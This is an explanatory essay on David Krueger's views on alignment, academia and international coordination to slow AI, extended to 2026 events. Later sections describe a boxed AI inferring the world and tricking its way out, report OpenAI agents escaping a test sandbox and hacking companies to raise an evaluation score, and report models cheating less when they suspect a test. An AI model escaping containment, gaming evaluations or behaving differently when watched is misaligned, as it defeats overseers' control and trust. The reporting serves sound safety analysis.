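# David Krueger's interviews on AI alignment and coordination during his Cambridge years (2021–2024)

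## The interviews, the Cambridge group and alignment research in universities

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher who works on reducing the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity. He did his PhD at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and led a research group at the University of Cambridge from June 2021 to September 2024. In late 2023 he was also a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that worked on how to evaluate the most capable AI systems, as he explained in the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). He then returned to Montreal, where he is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, according to *David Krueger*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

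Krueger worried about human extinction before he worried about AI. On the July 2024 panel *Current Issues in AI Safety*, he said he had been thinking about such risks for more than 15 years, at first assuming that AI would not arrive in his lifetime. He was then concerned with the collective action problem, in which people gamble with something everyone shares because they keep the gains while everyone bears the losses. In 2012 he came across an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and his estimate of how long AI would take to arrive fell from centuries to a couple of decades. He began graduate work the next year.

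Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, so a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs would count. Krueger usually used "existential safety" for work meant to reduce existential risk from AI, by technical or other means, though he sometimes used it only for reducing the risk of extinction, as in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). An aligned system can still add to existential risk, for example if it does exactly what a company wants and the company's aims are reckless. In the abstract of another talk, *AI Existential Safety*, Krueger accordingly presented alignment as one field that might contribute to existential safety, alongside technical work to support governance.

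### The interviews

The fullest account of his views in these years is a conversation of two hours and 45 minutes on The Inside View, a podcast on which guests explain their reasoning about existential risk from AI. Its host, Michaël Trazzi (2023), published highlights on 7 January 2023 as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*. ChatGPT was then about five weeks old and GPT-4 had not come out, so Krueger was speaking just before newspapers and governments took up AI risk. Trazzi still recommends the episode, with two others, to listeners interested in alignment research.

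*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) quotes Krueger several times. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, using a standard list of questions whose wording changed during the project. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would come, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what the safety community might do to prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community had made. McLean chose people for their seniority, their variety of opinion and background, and how easy they were to reach. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The participants included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early organisation in the field that several of them criticised.

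McLean's counts are therefore minimums. If six people made a complaint, the other eleven may never have discussed the subject. For Krueger's own views, the editing matters more than the sampling, because McLean chose which remarks to quote, paraphrased some of them, and gave no dates for individual conversations.

The Cambridge piece is a short question-and-answer article dated 1 November 2023. Krueger spoke to the Towards Data Science podcast in December 2020, before the group existed. He gave interviews to Nonzero, Le Pod and For Humanity after leaving Cambridge, the last of them after founding the nonprofit Evitable. Daniel Filan's episode list for AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, has no interview with him through episode 49.

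### A group without an agenda

Krueger told Trazzi that "agenda" was a very grandiose term. In AI safety, the word usually means a plan that diagnoses the danger and sets out a series of results that would remove it. Krueger said machine learning professors at his level or above would more likely say they were pursuing a few research directions. His method was to hire talented people of good character who understood machine learning and both understood and cared about the problem, and then to "just see what happens". According to Trazzi, Krueger had seven PhD students at the time and tried to help them drive their own research.

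He gave some of the reasons in *AI x-risk reduction: why I chose academia over industry*, a post he wrote in early 2021, before starting the job. He did not much like coding, was not a theoretician, and had far more ideas than he could pursue alone. He guessed that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in a company. He also wrote that any technical research he could imagine doing himself would have a fairly marginal impact, which gave him little reason to build a group around his own research plan.

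On the 2024 panel, Krueger also endorsed a portfolio approach to safety research. He argued that the field should try many things and encourage any plausible idea, because nobody really knows what will work. He complained about fashions that draw in newcomers for a couple of years at a time. His example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks, although he admitted that he had not kept up with recent progress there.

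Krueger himself made part of the opposite case, saying that someone with a clear agenda, a model of how it would substantially reduce the risk, and a well-examined belief that their own effort matters should probably pursue it directly. A lab that works on one problem also builds on its earlier work. The second student starts from the first one's code and failures, and the supervisor knows the literature thoroughly, which is hard to do across seven separate projects. A commenter on the 2021 post expected good research to enlarge the field more than mentoring would, because research opens up questions for others to work on, while any decent PhD programme can supply a mentor.

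The portfolio argument does not settle this, because it is about the field as a whole, and ten labs with a different agenda each would also diversify the field. The remaining argument for Krueger's arrangement is that it trains people to choose and defend their own problems, which is very valuable if trained people are the main product. However, the ten-researcher figure was a guess made in advance. The exponential growth he hoped for also requires graduates who go on to supervise others, and another commenter reminded him how hard it is to get a tenure-track job at a leading university.

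### Two communities that misread each other

In the conversation with Trazzi, Krueger described a mutual misunderstanding between machine learning researchers and what he called the existential safety community, the people who work on AI because they fear an existential catastrophe. This mattered to him because he was pessimistic that technical work would ever make AI existentially safe. He expected that people would at some point have to agree not to pursue a certain line of development, or not to deploy a certain kind of system. Such an agreement would take many people in academia and the wider world, most of whom had no particular interest in the subject.

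Krueger told the 2024 panel that as a student, around 2013, he thought the odds were roughly even that the machine learning field had good answers to the worry about AI escaping human control. He hoped to hear them, but people told him that they had never thought about it and that it seemed silly. Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher on the same panel, also remembered two very separate communities, and helped to organise conferences to get them talking. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) was still asking why so many researchers played the danger down.

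By then, many machine learning researchers did not dismiss the risk outright. McLean cites an AI Impacts survey of 2,704 researchers in the field, in which the median answer gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. These researchers may still not have changed what they work on, in which case Krueger's problem was as much their priorities as their understanding.

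Krueger complained that AI safety researchers talked mostly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, recounts a 2023 forum post in which he listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger answered that strangers with useful expertise could not help with work that never reached them. He concluded that funders should make funding conditional on legible output. He also voiced a suspicion, which he called cynical, that leaving work unpublished shields researchers from competition, though he said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

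Readers objected, one of them arguing that writing a conference paper takes time away from research and that thousands of people are already paid to produce legible papers. This seems a fair objection to a blanket rule, to the extent that some work does suffer when researchers take time to write a conference paper. But hardly any of those thousands are paid to write about existential safety, so Krueger's narrower point still holds.

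Krueger also criticized the quality of arguments on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community writes. He thought the forum had endorsed arguments that rest on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". According to Transformer, he wrote there that established academics see this and place the forum's members on the peak of "mount stupid", a joke name for the point where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. He still thought that many of the arguments pointed at something important, and that proper definitions and experiments could rescue them.

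That was also his way of bringing academics in. Once somebody states an outlandish-sounding idea with academic rigour, a computer science department can take it seriously, and people with no stake in existential risk can build on it. In the 2021 post he called a professorship a better "bully pulpit" than a company job, since it carries more status, many academics regard technology employees as sell-outs, and companies are unlikely to support governance that threatens their business. In the University of Cambridge interview, he wanted everyone to spend some time understanding the risks and then see what they could do in their own field. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a statement of his research interests, he expects most good work on governance to be highly interdisciplinary, with AI experts substantially involved.

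### Computing power and publication

Universities have far less computing power than the companies whose systems they want to study. A commenter on the 2021 post told Krueger that many people in language processing believed almost all the high-impact work of the previous three years had come from industry, so a safety-minded professor might achieve nothing beyond training future company staff. Krueger replied that academics could form partnerships with companies or lobby for large government funding. He also had more faith than most in toy problems, which are small artificial set-ups that isolate one behaviour, and he thought scaling laws would probably help, presumably because they let researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

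Krueger's own work gives the toy-problem reply some support. One study he described to the Cambridge interviewer used a synthetic content recommendation system, which learned to make its users more predictable instead of finding them better content. Showing this did not require a data centre. The reply is weaker for behaviour that appears only in the largest models. Transformer reported that training one of those in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, doubted that university computer science could support anything on that scale. US federal agencies also showed little interest in funding alignment research, and most organisations in the field turned to private donors.

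Krueger, by then in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that their work feels less relevant without access to them. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics do.

Another objection is that universities reward papers, whether or not the papers make anything safer. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum essay in favour of making safety a respected academic field, concedes that academia is slow and credentialist and encourages races to publish, but argues that the world relies on universities to tell knowledge from quackery. Krueger's reply was similar. When people described academic standards as hoops to jump through, he granted that there was some truth in this but said that they overlooked the standards' value to academics. He believed that without such standards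 it is much harder to tell whether research is making progress.

Neither reply removes the incentive. A student who needs publications will still lean towards questions they can finish by the deadline. Companies have their own bias. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. Academics may waste effort on minor papers, but they have no communications department to stop them from publishing unfavourable findings about a product.

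Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia had no shortage of students. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, but this is weak evidence of how much safety research happens in universities, because it measures how many people want to do the research and MATS is not a university programme. According to Transformer, companies and non-profits do a growing share of the work.

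Krueger's case has also weakened with time. In 2021 he thought academia began to look like a clear win over a horizon of five to ten years, and he agreed that the figure was more like 10 to 15 for someone just starting a PhD. In the later For Humanity interview he gave society less than five years to change course. On that estimate, starting a doctorate now looks like a poor way to reduce the risk. He had partly answered this objection in the 2021 post, arguing that if time is very short the chances are bad anyway, so it can make sense to plan for worlds where there is more time.

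### The safety community's mistakes

McLean asked respondents what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Six of the 17 criticised its messaging, and four thought that some people in it pushed views that were too extreme or too weird. Krueger, by contrast, thought in McLean's paraphrase that the community was too scared of sensationalist language such as "AI might take over", which gets attention and states the concern clearly. Elsewhere in the study he says that people fill the gaps in their knowledge with "wildly optimistic assumptions". If he is right, mild wording does not correct those assumptions.

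This is hard to reconcile with his advice on winning over machine learning researchers, who he said were put off by big claims with little evidence. He could reply that blunt statements are meant for the public and that colleagues need experiments, but colleagues also read newspapers. Two of McLean's respondents wanted more contact with academia, which sounds like Krueger, but McLean does not name them.

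Krueger was harsher in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that the community had made "many predictable mistakes" by ignoring structural causes of risk. He gave as an example its optimism that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. On the 2024 panel he attributed the neglect partly to ideas and partly to the people who had joined, who were overwhelmingly mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. Some of them believed that only a mathematical genius could contribute, which he had always thought was totally wrong. He wanted to bring in journalists, researchers from other fields and people who know how government works, and to engage with civil society. He had said much the same at another event the day before. Afterwards a listener with a technical background came up to him, persuaded that only governance mattered and feeling that he had nothing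 left to do himself.

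## Why he thought alignment research would not be enough without coordination

Krueger argued for coordination partly because he was pessimistic about alignment research, his own field. He told Trazzi that he did not think alignment was "a problem that can be solved". He said researchers could keep improving, but the bar for existential safety seemed so high that he did not expect them to reach it. In his Cambridge-era statement for the Future of Life Institute, he wrote somewhat more mildly that technical work could matter a good deal but would probably not determine the outcome.

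Krueger gave fuller reasons after leaving Cambridge, in an opening statement to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that developers know only approximately how to instil goals in an AI system, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent AI, one much smarter than people across the board, to take the resources people need to survive. He also said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, so a developer could get alignment right without being able to know it. In Tom Reed's summary of a podcast interview for the Effective Altruism Forum, the guest says that developers who end up with a weak model notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

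None of this proves that alignment is unsolvable. In two 2026 interviews for the magazine Merion West, which Mattila published as *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger said more cautiously that nobody knows how hard the problems are, and that they could take decades or be effectively unsolvable for the kind of systems companies now build. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that researchers will not solve them in time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees even with that weaker claim. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

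Krueger did not expect good research to settle the matter, because of safety-performance trade-offs, in which making a system safer, or checking that it is safe, means giving up speed, money or usefulness. He told Trazzi that many people worry about too little investment in research, while he thought most of the risk came from trade-offs in development and deployment. Those trade-offs would remain however far research advanced. If researchers cut the time for a thorough safety check from a year to a month, that should persuade some companies to run it, but others could still skip it to launch ahead of their rivals, since a month can matter a great deal in a close race.

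Krueger therefore concluded that people must be able to say together, "let's not deploy these kinds of systems right now", and that the "die hard people" who were already convinced could not manage it alone. Reed's guest thinks that fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow the most advanced AI development substantially. Both could be right, because those few leaders could perhaps give the orders but seem unlikely to give up something so lucrative unless voters, employees and experts push them to.

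### Why a developer would take the gamble

In his December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger said he expected developers to choose badly when they have to give something up for safety. He called safety a common good, which makes it a collective action problem of the kind that had worried him before AI did. Everyone alive benefits if a company avoids causing human extinction, but the company alone bears the burden of extra testing and delay, so it has too little reason to invest in safety.

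His example was a system that would make him a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He said he would like to think he would turn it down, but that if systems like that existed, "we're probably all going to die very quickly".

Krueger did not work the example through, so the arithmetic here is only an illustration. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If the owner values each life, including their own, at $10 million, the risk to their own life costs them $10, against a gain of $1 billion, so an owner who thinks only of themselves will take the deal. At the same value per life, the risk costs the world $80 billion, 80 times the profit, even before counting future generations.

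The danger also grows with the number of gambles. If people take a million such gambles independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With only a thousand gambles, it is about 0.1%.

A million billion-dollar deals would total a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year, so billion-dollar gambles at these odds would not kill everyone "very quickly". Krueger's conclusion holds only if the systems are riskier or people would accept the same risk for much less money. The second is easy to believe, since an owner who values the risk to their own life at $10 and ignores the risk to everyone else should take the gamble for $11. The gambles also might not be independent. If the systems share a design, they might all be safe or all be dangerous, which would make 63% too high.

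Krueger used the term "ditch of danger" for the point at which people are most tempted to gamble on deploying an AI system. A badly aligned system is not much use, so nobody has a reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts doing valuable work and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, but it still makes mistakes, its makers don't understand how it works, and it isn't trustworthy. This implies that alignment research can raise the risk for a while, by making a system useful before it is trustworthy.

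An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits this description fairly well, since it involved highly capable systems pursuing a goal in a way their developer had not wanted. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. But the incident happened in testing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause its own model training, so the incentive to press on has limits, at least after a public embarrassment.

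Even perfect alignment would leave open the question of whom the AI obeys. Krueger asked his audience to imagine everyone waking up a thousand times smarter. He could not say what would happen, but he doubted that existing laws and norms would be enough, because many people would start exploiting flaws in them that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. He expected roughly the same if AI systems obeyed their users, and he compared the result to anarchy, though he allowed that people might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. If AI systems obeyed their developer instead, power would become extremely concentrated, which he illustrated by asking what would happen if only Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter.

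Companies already mix the two by letting users direct a model within limits that the developer sets. This avoids the worst disorder, but somebody still has to decide who sets the limits, and alignment techniques can't determine that.

### Taxes and overhangs

Krueger said he hated the term "alignment tax", which some safety researchers use for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He also thought that talk of a negative tax, meaning that safety brings a net benefit, ignored many of the trade-offs, especially those involved in finding out whether a system is safe. A model that does what people ask is both better aligned and easier to sell, but requiring a person to review its decisions will slow it down, however well it behaves.

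Another objection is that a pause could make things worse by creating what researchers call a hardware overhang. While companies hold off on training larger models, chip factories keep running and the hardware piles up. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, and AI improves in a sudden jump instead of gradually enough for people to study each step.

Krueger replied that a jump was coming anyway, when companies take humans out of the loop, and he expected it to dwarf any effect of stockpiled chips. An organisation may need weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI might need milliseconds, and there are about 600 million milliseconds in a week. A responsible company that insisted on human discussion would be at an enormous disadvantage against one that plugged the AI "back into itself" and told it to improve.

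This is a good reason to think that gradual progress will not stay gradual. But the hardware overhang would remain, and a badly planned pause could produce both jumps together. Krueger's later proposal deals with the overhang more directly. In *AI is not inevitable* (2025), the essay announcing his nonprofit Evitable, he suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. If governments did that, no stockpile would build up.

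Amodei (2026) has a different complaint about the early calls for a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently in the world, so working on their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of study would now greatly reduce the risk.

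That may be right about research, but in his talk Krueger also worried about how long it takes to organise anything. He said that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, "and look at where we are", and that they had not yet agreed about AI. He thought people might need to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing. If a society waits until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying, it may have no means of stopping them.

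### Could rivals agree?

David Dalrymple, who until recently directed the £59 million British research programme Safeguarded AI, once shared the hope for coordination. His plans assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he no longer thought this feasible.

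Part of his reason was a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. Chinese leaders have reason to think the project might succeed, which gives them less reason to accept a slowdown. Dalrymple also thought alignment was going well enough that governments had less to fear from their own AI than from a rival who secretly broke an agreement to slow down. Cheating could be hard to detect, because a country can hide a data centre under a mountain, and a data centre, unlike a nuclear test, produces no shock waves or fallout.

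He conceded that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. Suppose, for example, that a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat on a slowdown agreement and win, and thinks this would be as bad as losing control of AI. It should sign if it puts the chance of losing control in an all-out race above 50%, but race if it puts that chance at 5%. Krueger thinks extinction is more likely than not on the current course, while Dalrymple puts the chance of doom below 5%. Much of their disagreement about coordination therefore comes from their different estimates of the risk, and Krueger's efforts to alarm people are also an attempt to change which agreements governments would rationally sign.

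Krueger also addressed the risk of cheating, telling the Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim "If we don't do it, then China will" was false, because the supply chain for advanced chips is extremely concentrated and governments could get rid of the chips and the factories. China's project to build its own chip industry weakens this answer, since success would make cheating easier. But the project had not yet succeeded when Dalrymple spoke, which if anything is an argument for acting soon.

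Krueger's favourite precedent is nuclear weapons, which have spread only gradually. In *AI is not inevitable* he argues that superintelligence should be easier to stop because it doesn't exist yet, and asks readers to imagine how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to build the first nuclear weapon. The actual history is less encouraging, since the United States built the first one itself, in secret, partly for fear that Germany would build one first. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War.

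Dalrymple still thought a narrower deal was possible, in which the United States and China would stop releasing their most advanced models openly and offer them only with safeguards against misuse. Both sides could accept this because it would let them keep racing, but for the same reason it would do little about the danger that worries Krueger most.

### Government power

Mattila, who describes himself as a sceptic of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, objected that limits on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. He expected heavy regulation to slow innovation and favour the firms with the best political connections. He wrote that when basic freedoms are at stake, the people who want to intervene should have to prove their case.

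Krueger shared some of this fear. Mattila asked him whether governments could require a human to stay in the loop, for instance by forbidding AI systems to control money. Krueger replied that enforcing such a rule would take unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI on their own computers and an open version of any new system tends to appear within about a year. He called this option "lock it down" and thought it dangerous because it concentrates power. Under the alternative, which he called "let it rip", people hand over their decisions to AI and hope for the best. He preferred to remove the giant data centres, the recent chips and the means of making more, while letting people keep their ordinary computers and phones, and to use the time to work out the technical and social questions properly.

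This reply is better than it may first appear, because inspecting a few factories and some very large buildings intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring every laptop. However, governments would still have to make sure that nobody was building in secret, and if programmers learned to do more with less hardware, governments might have to lower the limits towards the power of ordinary computers. Closing the factories would also be very expensive. Krueger told the committee that there may be less expensive ways, but that closing them was worth the expense if necessary. Mattila's demand for proof is harder to meet, because Krueger admits that nobody can say exactly how a catastrophe would unfold, though he argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason not to gamble.

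### From holding back to a moratorium

Krueger's reasoning has changed little since the Cambridge years, but his demands have grown. In January 2023 he wanted the ability to refuse particular systems. By December he was talking about forgoing much of AI for a long time, and by September 2026 he was calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on developing the most advanced AI, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*.

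His audience has changed too. At Cambridge he worked hard to win over other researchers. He told Mattila that he left the British government's AI safety team after a short time, mainly because the job kept him from speaking publicly and because he thought the team's research and testing were inadequate. Evitable uses media appearances to reach the general public, and its core message is that AI is "a political choice". In the For Humanity interview he also described AI as a crisis of governance and public awareness as well as a technical problem.

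Meanwhile, the AI industry moved some way towards his older position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement says society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), which is close to what Krueger had told Trazzi three and a half years earlier.

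In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He attributes its success partly to careful wording. The signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, said "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and did not spell out the full existential threat. Krueger had wanted many more people on board, and this is roughly how campaigners win them over, but it also meant asking for much less than he now wanted. He discussed what the letter got right and wrong on a podcast that August, Wright's *The AI Safety Vibe Shift* (2026).

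Amodei went further in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments also seek coordination with authoritarian states. His reasons were the OpenAI incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI. Krueger had warned of the second in 2023, when he talked about plugging an AI back into itself. He called such proposals "very, very welcome" but told Vennavally-Rao that they were "not going far enough, fast enough".

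The gap between them is clearest in Amodei's November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first and its benefits are so great. He asks instead for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the pace of development and the use of AI to improve itself. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

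These numbers are consistent with Krueger's account of safety as a common good. A company that waits alone bears the whole burden of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone, so it volunteers to wait two weeks and asks for a law that would make all its rivals wait two or three months. The numbers are also evidence against the most cynical version of that account, in which no company would give up anything.

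Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, had already asked after the September essay whether the industry should be left to regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei's turn to legislation in November partly addresses Karpf's concern because a law would bind Anthropic too, but until one passes, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait.

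## How he thought AI could become an existential danger

Krueger's argument for coordination assumes that people could lose control of AI. To take control from them, a system would need to understand a good deal about the world outside its own computer, so he and Trazzi discussed how much a system can work out from very little data.

### Learning about the world from inside a box

Krueger described a story he associated with LessWrong, in which people keep an extremely intelligent system cut off from the world and ask it one yes-or-no question a day. The system notices floating-point errors in its hardware, which are tiny rounding errors that occur because computers store numbers with limited digits. It uses them to reverse-engineer the entire outside world, then works out a plan to trick everybody and get out. Krueger said that people who tell such stories don't know how smart a superintelligence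 will be, so they assume it is "arbitrarily smart". He wasn't sure how many people really believe this, though he said some lean towards it.

The restriction in the story is weaker than it sounds, because yes-or-no answers limit what the system can tell people but not what it can learn from their questions. If someone asks whether a certain drug will shrink tumours in mice, the system learns that there are drugs, tumours and mice, and that somebody probably wants to cure cancer. It would learn much less from rounding errors. It might work out what kind of chip it runs on, but many possible worlds could contain that chip. However intelligent the system is, it can only guess between worlds that would give it identical data.

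Krueger was intuitively skeptical of the story, but he thought it more important to test such intuitions than to argue about them. He wanted to know at what point a system can reconstruct the real world from a very limited interaction, or at least narrow the possibilities to a set of worlds that includes the real one. Researchers could, for example, build a simulated world, show a model a small part of it and measure how well the model predicts the rest. A believer in the story could always reply that a smarter system would do better, so the trend from small models to large ones would be more informative than any single result.

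He described another way a boxed system could become dangerous. It might already have many concepts and possible models of how the world works, and lack only the data to tell which model is right. Its box could be a text interface, or a house that a household robot has never left. It might get out because it decides to explore, because somebody makes a mistake, or because somebody releases it deliberately. It would then start learning about everything outside its old domain, and could become much more intelligent very quickly.

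A few observations could be enough for a system to narrow many possible models of the world to one. Suppose it has about a million candidate models and can always find a yes-or-no observation on which half the remaining candidates predict "yes" and half "no". Each observation halves the list, so 20 of them reduce 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates to one. A robot that walked out of the front door might make 20 such observations in minutes.

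It would take much longer with badly chosen observations. If 99% of the candidates predict "yes" every time, each observation provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average instead of one, and the system needs roughly 250 observations. The correct candidate also has to be on the list. If all million are wrong, the system will reject them all or settle on a wrong one.

If Krueger is right, testing a system in an isolated environment can show what it knows but not how fast it would learn outside. Today's leading models don't fit his example very well, though, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text about the world before anyone puts them in a test environment. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026, for example, already knew that the internet existed.

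### Guessing that it is a test

The UK AI Security Institute, the successor to the taskforce where Krueger worked, later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This is a small version of Krueger's question, since the model is given only a task and has to guess who set it and why. But it has learned a lot about AI companies and how they test their products, so it is choosing between explanations it already has, as in Krueger's second example. The result is therefore not evidence that a system could work out what the world is like from rounding errors. The 96% also wouldn't show that the model can recognize tests if it suspected them just as often in ordinary use.

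Whether the suspicion changes what the model does matters most for safety. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, researchers' readings of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

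A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. Another LessWrong user, peralice, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that the line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the previous version. A model that cheats less when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the prompt told the model about the test, so the model did not have to infer that it was being tested.

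### How fast the change could come

McLean asked his respondents about human-level AI, which *Big Picture AI Safety* defines as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Krueger saw a 60–80% chance that people would build it primarily from deep learning. He thought models like the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, might be its largest part, but that it would probably also have many components nobody had invented yet. He imagined a collection of neural networks that communicate with each other and sometimes operate as one. Such designs often fail because researchers have to spend a long time tuning them, and he expected AI to take over the tuning.

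He therefore saw the moment when AI becomes able to do AI research as a critical threshold, as did two other respondents, Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger. Krueger said human bandwidth was a serious bottleneck because people make only a few decisions a day. He thought that if humans were a million times faster, they could design much better systems just by thinking more intelligently about the details.

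Takeoff is the transition from AI that society can absorb to AI far beyond human ability. Krueger found it highly plausible that this would take less than a month. Very smart AI might already be widely used at the start of that month, disrupting society without overturning it, and at the end there would be "superhuman AI systems running amok". Self-improving AI could cause this, as could international tensions that lead people to abandon safeguards, or systems that rapidly acquire more computing power, data or robots. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Of the five respondents whose views McLean counts, four thought a very fast takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely.

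The best evidence on the threshold comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

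Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated how much AI must be helping each researcher. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms have sped up, the algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which

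speed of finding better algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

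Krueger's figure of a million is far larger than ten. In the same formula, it would make algorithms improve a thousand times as fast, so a year's progress on them would take about nine hours. The formula may be badly wrong so far from present conditions, and experiments take time to run however fast the researchers think, so this is not a forecast. But it makes a takeoff of under a month easier to take seriously.

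METR's findings support Krueger's view that AI can speed up its own development, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The findings fit less well with the idea of a threshold, because progress at Anthropic sped up before AI could do all of the research itself. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The findings also don't show that faster research leads to disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low.

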